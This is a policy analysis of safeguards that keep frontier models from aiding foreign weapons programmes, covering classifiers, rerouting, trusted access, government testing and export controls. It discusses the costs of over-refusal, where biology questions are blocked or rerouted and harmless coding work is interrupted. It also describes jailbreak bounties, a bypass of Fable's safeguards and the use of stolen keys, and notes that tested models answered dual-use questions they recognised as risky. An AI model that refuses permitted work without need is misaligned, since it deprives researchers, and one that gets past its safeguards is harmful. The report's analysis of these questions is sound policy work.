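Anthropic trains its biology classifiers on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about which subjects to allow. The classifiers are also the main difference between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has stricter safeguards and is for general use.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent almost all biology questions to an older model, Opus 4.8, rather than refusing them outright (HLTH, 2026). Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers. In August Anthropic retrained the classifier, which reduced these diversions by about 85%. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Fable 5 could now help with laboratory results, symptoms and coursework, but still passed questions on virology, toxicology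 and molecular design to Opus 5. Among its reasons for these limits, the company cited an American intelligence assessment that several foreign governments probably have active offensive programmes, which access to frontier models could speed up.

Sending a question to a weaker model instead of refusing it still gives a student or doctor a useful answer, but the protection depends on how much weaker the second model is. Fable passed its virology questions to Opus 5, the model that drafted a full orthopoxvirus grant application in about an hour. The weaker models are also improving. In a 24-hour protein design test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, below Mythos 5.2 at 85.1% but above Mythos 5.1 at 79.1%, which Anthropic had reserved for vetted users.

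Classifiers also have to withstand people trying to defeat them. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past the classifiers on a whole range of questions, and more than 100 hackers a month have taken part. In February 2026 it knew of no such method in public circulation, but admitted that it had been slow to fix the ones it learned of privately. In October Anthropic (2026) reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons, taking a day or two instead of weeks or months. Such a system should help the company find weaknesses before attackers do. But a state with its own capable models could presumably automate the search too, and it would not report what it found for a $45,000 reward.

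### Keeping the conversations

A month of a user's questions may reveal a project that a single question rarely would. The chikungunya case began with one blocked request, which led investigators to a platform serving dozens of scientists. Records of users' questions also help a company notice when someone has stolen a customer's access key, because the thief behaves differently from the customer.

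For this reason Anthropic keeps conversations with Mythos models for 30 days by default. Many businesses object, especially if their questions contain patients' records or molecules they have not yet patented. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a compromise worked out with more than 100 customers. The conversations stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where automated monitoring checks them. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and 5.1 with no data retained.

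The compromise suits a hospital or a bank whose key might be stolen, but it seems less suitable for a front company, which would control the storage where the evidence is kept.

### Trusted access

Under trusted access, a company gives sensitive capabilities only to users whose identity and institution it has checked. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers vetted researchers its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. The programme was still invitation-only when Mythos 5.1 came out in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1*. By the release of Mythos 5.2, researchers could apply.

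Even before this programme, Anthropic had exempted some users from its classifiers. In February 2026 one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Anthropic was also willing to serve its models without classifiers to any authorised user on the US government's secret networks, and millions of Americans hold the necessary clearances. Since November 2025 it has exempted named employees of large organisations instead of exempting whole organisations at once. OpenAI announced a similar scheme for vetted institutions working in biodefence and the life sciences, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, with GPT-5 in August 2025.

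A weapons scientist might pass the vetting or steal the key of someone who has passed it. Anthropic considers both unlikely, but it expects to grant more exemptions over time, and each one adds a key that someone could steal. The company monitors exempt users' activity and searches criminal markets for their keys.

### Ten weapons scientists among a million biologists

Weapons scientists are so rare that even a very accurate filter would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000,000 people ask a model about biology and that 10 of them are weapons scientists. A filter catches 95% of the weapons scientists and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

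*people flagged = 0.95 × 10 + 0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,009*

Fewer than 10 of these 10,009 people, or about one in a thousand, are weapons scientists. For half of the flagged people to be weapons scientists, the filter could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 105,000.

The example's 95% is far too high for state scientists, because one who asks for help with a grant or a drug looks like any other biologist. Classifiers also check individual messages, so small error rates add up. If a classifier is wrong about one harmless question in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt nearly 10% of innocent users who ask 100 questions each. In practice, the errors would fall mostly on virologists and toxicologists, whose ordinary work sounds the most alarming.

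A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If it had the same error rates as the first but was independent of it, about nine weapons scientists and 100 innocent people would be left, so roughly one in twelve of those remaining would be a weapons scientist. An investigator who looks at employers, funding and payment records might come close to that independence. A second program that reads the same conversation would repeat many of the first one's mistakes.

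The harm from these errors depends on what the company does to the people it flags. If each of the 10,000 innocent people gets a weaker answer and loses an hour, together they lose about five years of one person's working time. If each loses three months to a ban and an appeal, the total is 2,500 years. Automatic rerouting is therefore defensible at error rates too high to justify automatic bans or reports to the police. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) allows for a range of responses, from a warning to closing the account.

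Trusted access reduces the number of people to check, so a larger share of those refused are weapons scientists. Suppose that only 20,000 of the million need the restricted abilities, and that all ten weapons scientists apply along with them. A check with the same error rates would turn away 9.5 weapons scientists and 200 legitimate applicants on average. About one refusal in 22 would be a weapons scientist, compared with one in a thousand for the filter, and the number of innocent people affected would fall from 10,000 to 200. The check can also use evidence that a classifier doesn't have, such as publications and laboratory approvals.

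These odds depend on strict classifiers for everyone else, because a weapons scientist has no reason to apply for access if the ordinary model will answer the same questions.

### Who pays for caution

Restrictions on dangerous knowledge hinder biologists first. In August 2026 Anthropic itself described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A better classifier would only partly solve this, because the same question can be about both a poison and a medicine. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

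Rerouting can also make research harder to repeat, because two models may have contributed to one analysis. IntuitionLabs advises scientists to record the exact model, the time and every switch to another model, and to rerun important analyses.

Access is unequal even among scientists whom nobody suspects. *Mythos the rise of AGI*, a complaint posted on LessWrong, argues that biology should not be limited to companies that can pay for it. Price is probably a smaller obstacle than vetting. Mythos 5.2 costs from $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that it reads and $40 per million that it writes, which is little compared with the cost of running a laboratory. Anthropic also offers up to $50,000 in credits per research project, according to its *Expanding support for scientists*. Vetting may be harder for a virologist at a small university in a poor country, who is less likely to have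 a security office, a famous employer or anyone the company can telephone.

Scientists in blocked countries cannot apply, even for ordinary civilian research. Some diseases they study, including bird flu, can cross borders, so if the block slows research on an outbreak in China, people elsewhere may also suffer. This harm is easy to leave out of *C*, the cost of denial, because it is hard to measure.

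The companies lose sales too. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the 2025 ownership rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Reasons to loosen and reasons to tighten

Anthropic's head of life sciences said the company wanted Claude to be used for a sizeable share of the world's life sciences research (CNBC, *Anthropic launches Claude Life Sciences to give researchers an AI efficiency boost*, 2025). Wrongly blocking researchers' questions works against that aim and may send them to a competitor.

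Competition also weakens safety commitments. Anthropic once committed to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In 2026 it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not follow those recommendations alone. It argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument is reasonable, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in continuing to sell its models.

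Tighter rules can also benefit a company commercially. Regional blocks make it harder for Chinese competitors to copy its model. Vetting creates a premium product. A company that already has expensive safeguards also gains if the law requires its rivals to build them.

Anthropic decides which outside biologists may use its strongest model, but it also does research that may compete with theirs. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) reported in September that the company had its own laboratory and was expanding its work on drugs. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic has refused anyone for competing with it, but a rejected applicant could not easily find out.

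## What can the US government test or require before a model is released?

The US government tests many American AI models before release, but only because the developers let it. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security has pointed out that no federal policy requires anyone to assess whether a new model could help make a biological weapon. In June 2026 the White House created a formal review for the most powerful models, but it is also voluntary and selects models by their hacking ability.

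### What five companies agreed to

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first testing agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. CAISI has since renegotiated them to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI.

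Under these agreements, CAISI examines models before and after release, mainly for hacking, biological and chemical risks. Developers often supply a version with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can also see the answers those safeguards would block. This version is also the closest to what a foreign state would have if it stole the weights. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some tests can run on classified systems. By May 2026, CAISI had finished more than 40 evaluations, about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased models.

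Very little of this has reached the public. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart published joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, covering biology and hacking, and CAISI later published tests of Chinese models. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency. By November 2026 the centre had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

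The centre also had a new name by then, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to the version of the story in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). This arrangement might help the White House act sooner on a worrying result, but it also brings the testers closer to officials who have promised to speed up American AI. While the results stay secret, outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has softened a warning.

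The centre's partners still publish. On October 28, 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the centre. It has 600 realistic chemistry questions that could serve a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions resemble those that state-linked researchers asked in Anthropic's September cases. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly on average. The best reached about 67%. Models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. Scale's researchers found no tendency to refuse more often when the models rated the risk high and the benefit low, though they had expected one.

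DualChem is only indirect evidence about foreign weapons programmes, because Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, wanted to know how much a novice could gain. Its scores on written questions also don't measure uplift, since nobody used the answers to do anything. Scale isn't wholly disinterested, because Meta, which builds frontier models, bought 49% of it in 2025. The finding about refusals is still useful, since it applies regardless of who is asking.

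The partnership began in February 2025 and took 20 months to produce its first benchmark. Anthropic took only 13 months to go from Claude Opus 4, its first model with the stronger biological safeguards, to Mythos 5.

### Why nuclear tests need the Energy Department

Tests in biology and chemistry draw mostly on published science, so a company can hire experts to write and mark them. But American law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as restricted data, even if a private citizen works it out alone. A company would therefore struggle to compile an answer key lawfully, and without one it could not tell a correct answer from a plausible one. Even the choice of questions might reveal which problems matter. Most of the people who can write and mark such a test work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains the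 American nuclear arsenal, or for its laboratories.

Anthropic began working with the NNSA in 2024. The agency's experts tested Claude and drew up a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from an ordinary one about power stations, medicine or arms control. They kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's engineers to use it. The engineers built a classifier from the list, tested it on artificial questions, and began running it on some of Claude's traffic.

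In August 2025 Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. On the artificial questions it caught 94.8% of the worrying ones and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. The zero is less impressive than it looks. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* harmless questions, its true error rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as about

*3 ÷ n*

If the classifier were tested on 150 harmless questions, a hypothetical number, its true false-alarm rate could be 2%, or 20,000 false alarms in a million harmless conversations. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations when news from the Middle East had people asking about nuclear weapons.

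These figures measure how well the classifier applies the NNSA's list, not how much Claude would help a weapons programme. The government and an AI company have worked together most closely on nuclear weapons, where a model probably adds little. Biology has no equivalent of the NNSA, and several agencies share responsibility for it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks, had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models reach that level.

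*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a note from the law firm Skadden by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, explains that the developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days, under protections for the developer's trade secrets. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", chosen with the government, before any wider release. The order rules out using any of this to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

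The benchmark does not measure help with CBRN weapons. A general-purpose model that is very good at hacking will often be good at biology too, so the NSA may still cover many of the chatbots that could help with these weapons. But the benchmark does not work for biological AI models, because a model trained only on protein sequences cannot write malicious code and so would never qualify, however much it helped a weapons scientist. Biden's rescinded order had a separate and much lower threshold for biological models.

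A reasonable argument for starting with hacking is that officials and software companies who get a powerful model a month early can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers have it, while nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in a month. This justifies giving defenders early access to good hacking models, but not leaving biology out of the tests.

In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, Rosen and O'Brien collected comments from colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, on the day the order came out. Theo Bearman wanted the NSA to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities when it decides which models to cover. Otherwise, he warned, the government might not see those risks before they materialise. He also criticised the lack of any role for outside evaluators, who, he said, already struggle to reach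 firm conclusions in the time companies give them. O'Brien wanted the process to include models that companies use internally and never release.

Testing a model's biological abilities takes longer than testing its hacking abilities. A computer can run thousands of simulated attacks overnight, but the laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks, nearly twice the maximum access period. To assess a model's biological abilities before its release, officials would have to rely on written questions and short planning exercises.

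### What was in force by December 2026

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which mainly aims to get frontier models to soldiers and intelligence officers quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with industry on protecting data centres and advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The protection against theft is the part most relevant to foreign weapons programmes.

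The White House finished the voluntary framework for reviewing covered models in August and showed an outline to a few companies, but had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. More than two dozen advocates from the left and the right wrote to demand its release, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, as LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. The public therefore cannot check whether the framework includes any test for CBRN risks beyond what the order requires.

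The testing agreements, the order and its framework all depend on the developer's consent, but the administration still has some power over developers. The Congressional Research Service notes that by July 2026 the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, even though there was no law on testing.

California has gone further than the federal government. Its law SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with CBRN weapons. LaCasse describes two more laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors. Their deadlines fall in 2028 and 2029. A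 state can do little about nuclear secrets or foreign intelligence services.

### The bills OpenAI endorsed

On September 15, 2026, OpenAI backed three bills that it said would help prevent AI models from accelerating the threat of biological weapons and synthetic viruses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026). The bills would have the government improve the biological data and measurements that scientists use, partly to train AI, but none would require an AI company to test a model.

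The largest is the U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026). It would require the Energy Department to build a single portal where researchers could access biological data, starting with a pilot within two years. The portal would cost $340 million over its first three years and $80 million a year after that, according to NSCEB's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), a summary by a commission that Congress set up to study biotechnology and national security. The commission argues mainly on competitive grounds, saying that China exploits public American data while closing off its own. The portal would have cybersecurity rules and regular independent checks on who gets access.

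The U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) would have NIST define what makes a biological dataset ready for training AI, and would apply that standard to data from many federally funded projects. It also provides for a public database where agencies may publish such data. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Standards and Calibration for American Leadership in Engineering Biology Act* (2026), or SCALE Biology Act, would authorise $348 million over five years for NIST to improve measurement in biology. Its aims include voluntary technical standards that address biosecurity.

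Better data could help scientists build detectors and vaccines, which is probably what OpenAI has in mind. The bills may well be good science policy, but they are an odd response to the threat OpenAI cited, because the same data would improve biological AI models and a public database would be open to foreign institutes.

OpenAI also endorsed part of a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. That part would require leading AI companies to submit their models to independent reviewers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The reviewers would examine how a company develops its models and what safety measures it has. Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026) calls this the first time OpenAI has publicly supported such a federal requirement.

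A few days earlier, OpenAI had asked Congress for national rules that depend on a model's abilities, including incident reports and required evaluations before deployment, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. OpenAI had reasons to want a common rule, since it already pays for tests that some rivals skip, and in July the Wall Street Journal had revealed ChatGPT's answers to people asking about poisons and biological weapons.

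### Compulsory tests and DNA screening

The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would require the most of developers. It would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and weights if the department asked. A company that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. In September 2026 the two senators wrote to congressional leaders to urge a vote and argued that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Their letter cited AI agents that had hacked into websites.

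In a third effort, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill, which had no public text, after an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that the race to build self-improving models might lead to human extinction. LaCasse cites sources who thought the bill was the only realistic chance of passing AI safety legislation before the elections. Klobuchar promised "commonsense guardrails", which might or might not include tests for biological risks.

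Congress could also act at the stage where a design is physically made. Many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that can check the orders for dangerous pathogens. The screening policy that began with Biden's executive order binds only buyers with federal research money. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act would close that gap by regulating the supplier. The Commerce Secretary would have to make gene synthesis companies screen both orders and customers (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the bill, and Klobuchar supports it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed it and noted that many leading American firms already meet such standards,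 so the extra cost would fall mainly on firms that do not.

Screening DNA orders protects much better against amateurs than against states, because a government can make DNA in its own laboratories or order it from a domestic supplier that doesn't screen orders. American screening would still make it harder for a front company to buy DNA from an American firm, and it works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight one.

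| Bill | Who would have to act | Last public step before the elections |
|---|---|---|
| Web of Biological Data Act | Energy Department | Went to the Senate energy committee in June 2026 |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | NIST and agencies that fund research | Went to the Senate commerce committee in March 2026 |
| SCALE Biology Act | NIST | Went to the House science committee in May 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Leading AI companies | Pending in September 2026 |
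| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Developers of very large models | Sponsors sought a vote in September 2026 |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune bill | Unknown | Under negotiation in September 2026 |
| Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act | Gene synthesis companies | Introduced in January 2026 |

None of these had become law when Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled before the campaign that the House would not act on AI until after the vote. Any bill that has not passed when the old Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. The new majorities probably improve the chances of compulsory testing, but Trump can veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX", but he might be friendlier to a bill about foreign weapons or DNA screening, since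 his Action Plan asked for screening.

### Should testing be compulsory?

A voluntary system is likely to miss some of the developers it most needs to cover, because a company with a dangerous model and a tight schedule can decline to join. Levi and colleagues note that companies that stay out may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. That gives a company that sells to the Pentagon a reason to join, but it matters little to a small biotechnology firm that gives away a protein design model.

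Legal requirements might make companies less forthcoming. Companies now give the government models without safeguards and can discuss awkward results informally, but if they faced fines of $1 million a day, their lawyers would want to approve every answer. A right to demand weights would also create a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive model details held in federal systems under a voluntary scheme could attract attackers. A government collection of the best American weights would be an obvious target for foreign adversaries.

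A law requiring tests would not necessarily make them less secret. Officials could force every company to take a test and classify all the results, or run a voluntary scheme and publish most of them. The government has good reason to keep the questions and the model's answers secret, but less obvious reason to hide which models it tested, for which kinds of weapon, and whether the company fixed what the testers found. Because the centre publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether it tested Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological risks.

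The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would put the whole testing programme in the Energy Department, which makes sense for nuclear weapons because the department has the expertise. The FRONTIER Act's independent reviewers could work well in biology and chemistry, where much of the expertise is in universities and private laboratories, but most would lack the clearances for nuclear tests. A sensible law would probably use both the department and independent reviewers, and let the agencies decide the details of the tests, since Congress is unlikely to amend a statute each time a benchmark becomes too easy for new models.

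The burden on small developers depends on where the threshold is set. Suppose, for illustration, that a full set of biological tests costs $1 million. That adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $100 million to train, but doubles the cost of one that took $1 million. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations spares nearly all small developers, but it also exempts most biological AI models, which are far smaller. Rules based on a model's abilities, as OpenAI proposes, would close this gap, but someone would have to test each model to find out whether the rules apply. If the government paid for a short, cheap screening test, and only models that did well on it had to take the full set, most university laboratories would avoid the expense.

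Testing can help keep a model from a foreign weapons programme only if someone acts on a bad result, for example by adding safeguards, limiting the model to vetted users or not releasing it. Bearman, a colleague of Rosen and O'Brien, wanted the White House framework to set clear expectations for how companies act on findings before they release a model more widely. Without such expectations, even a compulsory test would let the company that wants to sell the model decide what to do about the result.

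## Can export controls keep American models from foreign weapons programmes?

Export law is compulsory, unlike the government's testing agreements. The Commerce Department can forbid a company from supplying foreigners, and in June 2026 it first used this power on specific AI models. But Congress and BIS designed the law for things that cross a border, such as chips, machine tools and files. A foreign scientist who queries a model on an American server receives only answers, and it is doubtful whether the law covers those.

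### What counts as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of dual-use goods, software and technology. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. A company that exports a controlled item without a licence risks fines, and its staff can go to prison.

Sending a model's weights to another country is plainly an export, whether on a disk or over the internet. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) calls the weights "the cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself.

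An export can also take place without anything leaving the country. If a company reveals controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States who is not a permanent resident, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Direct access to a model's weights probably qualifies, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. If BIS controlled the weights, an AI company could need a licence before giving a Chinese engineer on a work visa access to them.

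Remote use is much harder to fit into the law. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that a customer who uses cloud software without receiving its code or underlying technology has not received an export. Companies have relied on these opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026, according to a note by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, evidently to close this gap. The bill would let BIS control remote use, but it was still pending in June.

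Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that a single answer from a model might be an export if it contained "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. This theory suits biology and chemistry fairly well, because BIS already controls the technology for producing many dangerous pathogens and toxins. It would be awkward in practice, because a company can't apply for a licence for an answer that its model has not yet written, and the law wouldn't cover an answer that only repeated a published paper.

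### Lists, end uses and published material

BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code and the reasons for controlling it. The list includes advanced AI chips but not AI models, and exporters can send unlisted items to most of the world without a licence.

The end-use rules apply even to unlisted items. An exporter needs a licence for any item covered by the regulations if it knows the item will help someone develop, make or use chemical or biological weapons in any country. A similar rule for nuclear explosives exempts some close allies. "Knowledge" includes awareness that this is highly probable, and BIS can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids finding out.

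The regulations also restrict what Americans do even when they export nothing. An American company may not knowingly support a chemical or biological weapons programme without a licence, and support includes performing a service. Of the rules in existing law, this one seems to fit best when a model answers a weapons scientist's questions, because it applies whether or not an answer counts as an export, though it still depends on what the company knows.

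BIS can remove doubt about that by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. The letter takes effect at once, without public notice. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to Chinese firms that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains.

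The regulations exclude published material, so BIS generally does not control software or technology that anyone may obtain without restriction. A developer that posts its model's weights online therefore removes them from export control. *Harvard Law Review* suggests that this exclusion might have helped Anthropic in June, because so many people were using its model. That seems doubtful, since the public could use the model but never had a copy of it.

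### One military institute and a cloud service

A military medical institute in a country under an American arms embargo might buy access to an American model from a reseller in Singapore. Its virologists might then use the model, which runs on a server in Virginia, to plan experiments. A lawyer would have to answer several questions to determine whether the developer had broken export law.

1. Has the developer published the weights? It has not, so the regulations can apply to them.
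2. Has the developer exported anything to the institute? On the view BIS took in its old opinions, no, because the weights stayed in Virginia. If the developer also keeps a copy in a Singapore data centre, it has exported the weights to Singapore, but the institute still doesn't have them.
3. Is the model on the control list? No.
4. Does the developer know that it is helping a weapons programme? It sees a Singaporean customer and some questions about a virus. If its investigators trace the account to the institute and find good evidence of weapons work, it has to stop. If they find only that military scientists are studying a virus, as Anthropic did in the chikungunya case, the answer is unclear.
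5. Has BIS sent the developer a letter about the institute or the reseller? If so, the developer can no longer plead ignorance.

Most of the difficulty is in the fourth question. The developer can read the conversations but may not know who is asking. American intelligence may know what the institute does but not that it has an account. A new law on remote use would close the gap in the second question but would not resolve the fourth.

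### The weights control that nobody had to obey

The United States briefly put model weights on the control list. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* created entry 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send these weights almost anywhere, except to certain users in allied countries, and BIS would normally have refused to grant one.

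The rule also covered models that foreigners had trained abroad on chips subject to American controls. Simpson Thacher (2025) pointed out that a Chinese company would have needed permission from Washington to give its own model to another Chinese company inside China. It is hard to see how BIS could have enforced that. The rule exempted open-weight models.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but companies generally did not have to comply until May 15, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, so the control on weights never bound anyone. BIS did not delete the entry until November 2026, so it was still in the regulations, though unenforced, when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

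Even if enforced, a control on weights would not have stopped the institute in the example, because it never receives them. A licence requirement would not have stopped a spy from stealing the weights either, though the rule might have helped by limiting how many copies companies kept in foreign data centres.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave Claude Mythos 5 to a few organisations for defensive computer security work. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past one of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of it.

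The two sides disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A source familiar with the company says Anthropic had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat (Fortune, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

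On June 12, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere, including people in the United States and its own employees. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government had recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people over "a narrow potential jailbreak".

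The order was about hacking, not CBRN weapons. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. The bypass concerned finding software flaws. Lutnick cited a rule on exports for military intelligence purposes and a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology, but not the end-use rules for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), based on a copy of the letter, reports that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary.

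The order changed almost nothing for a foreign virologist. Fable 5 was still routing nearly all biology questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed available, so the virologist could have asked Opus 4.8 directly on June 13 and received much the same answer.

### How the order ended

Cybersecurity experts were among the first to object. Over the weekend, more than 80 executives and experts in the field signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. Lutnick gave way in two steps. On June 26 he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos therefore came back before Fable, even though Mythos had fewer safeguards. This order is less surprising given that the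 government knew who would be using Mythos.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the risk that they would reach the wrong hands. Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged both extraordinarily strong.

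Anthropic also promised to give officials expanded early access to any new model that advances the frontier in an area relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. The company will tell the government quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them. It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and work with other companies towards a voluntary common standard. These promises go beyond the dispute that led to them. For instance, officials should now see a report like the one in September on state-linked biologists before it is published.

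Anthropic gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Several of them, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the one working demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, this bypass gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't have got from other models. But Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, and the test doesn't show what else someone might have extracted from Fable in the same way. Officials may have worried more about the next bypass than this one, but they never argued this publicly.

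### Did the Commerce Department have the power?

The order had three legal weaknesses. The military intelligence rule covers certain countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. The section on emerging technology had never been used for this purpose, and a bipartisan group of members of Congress asked in their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice that the Act requires. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no other agency had reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

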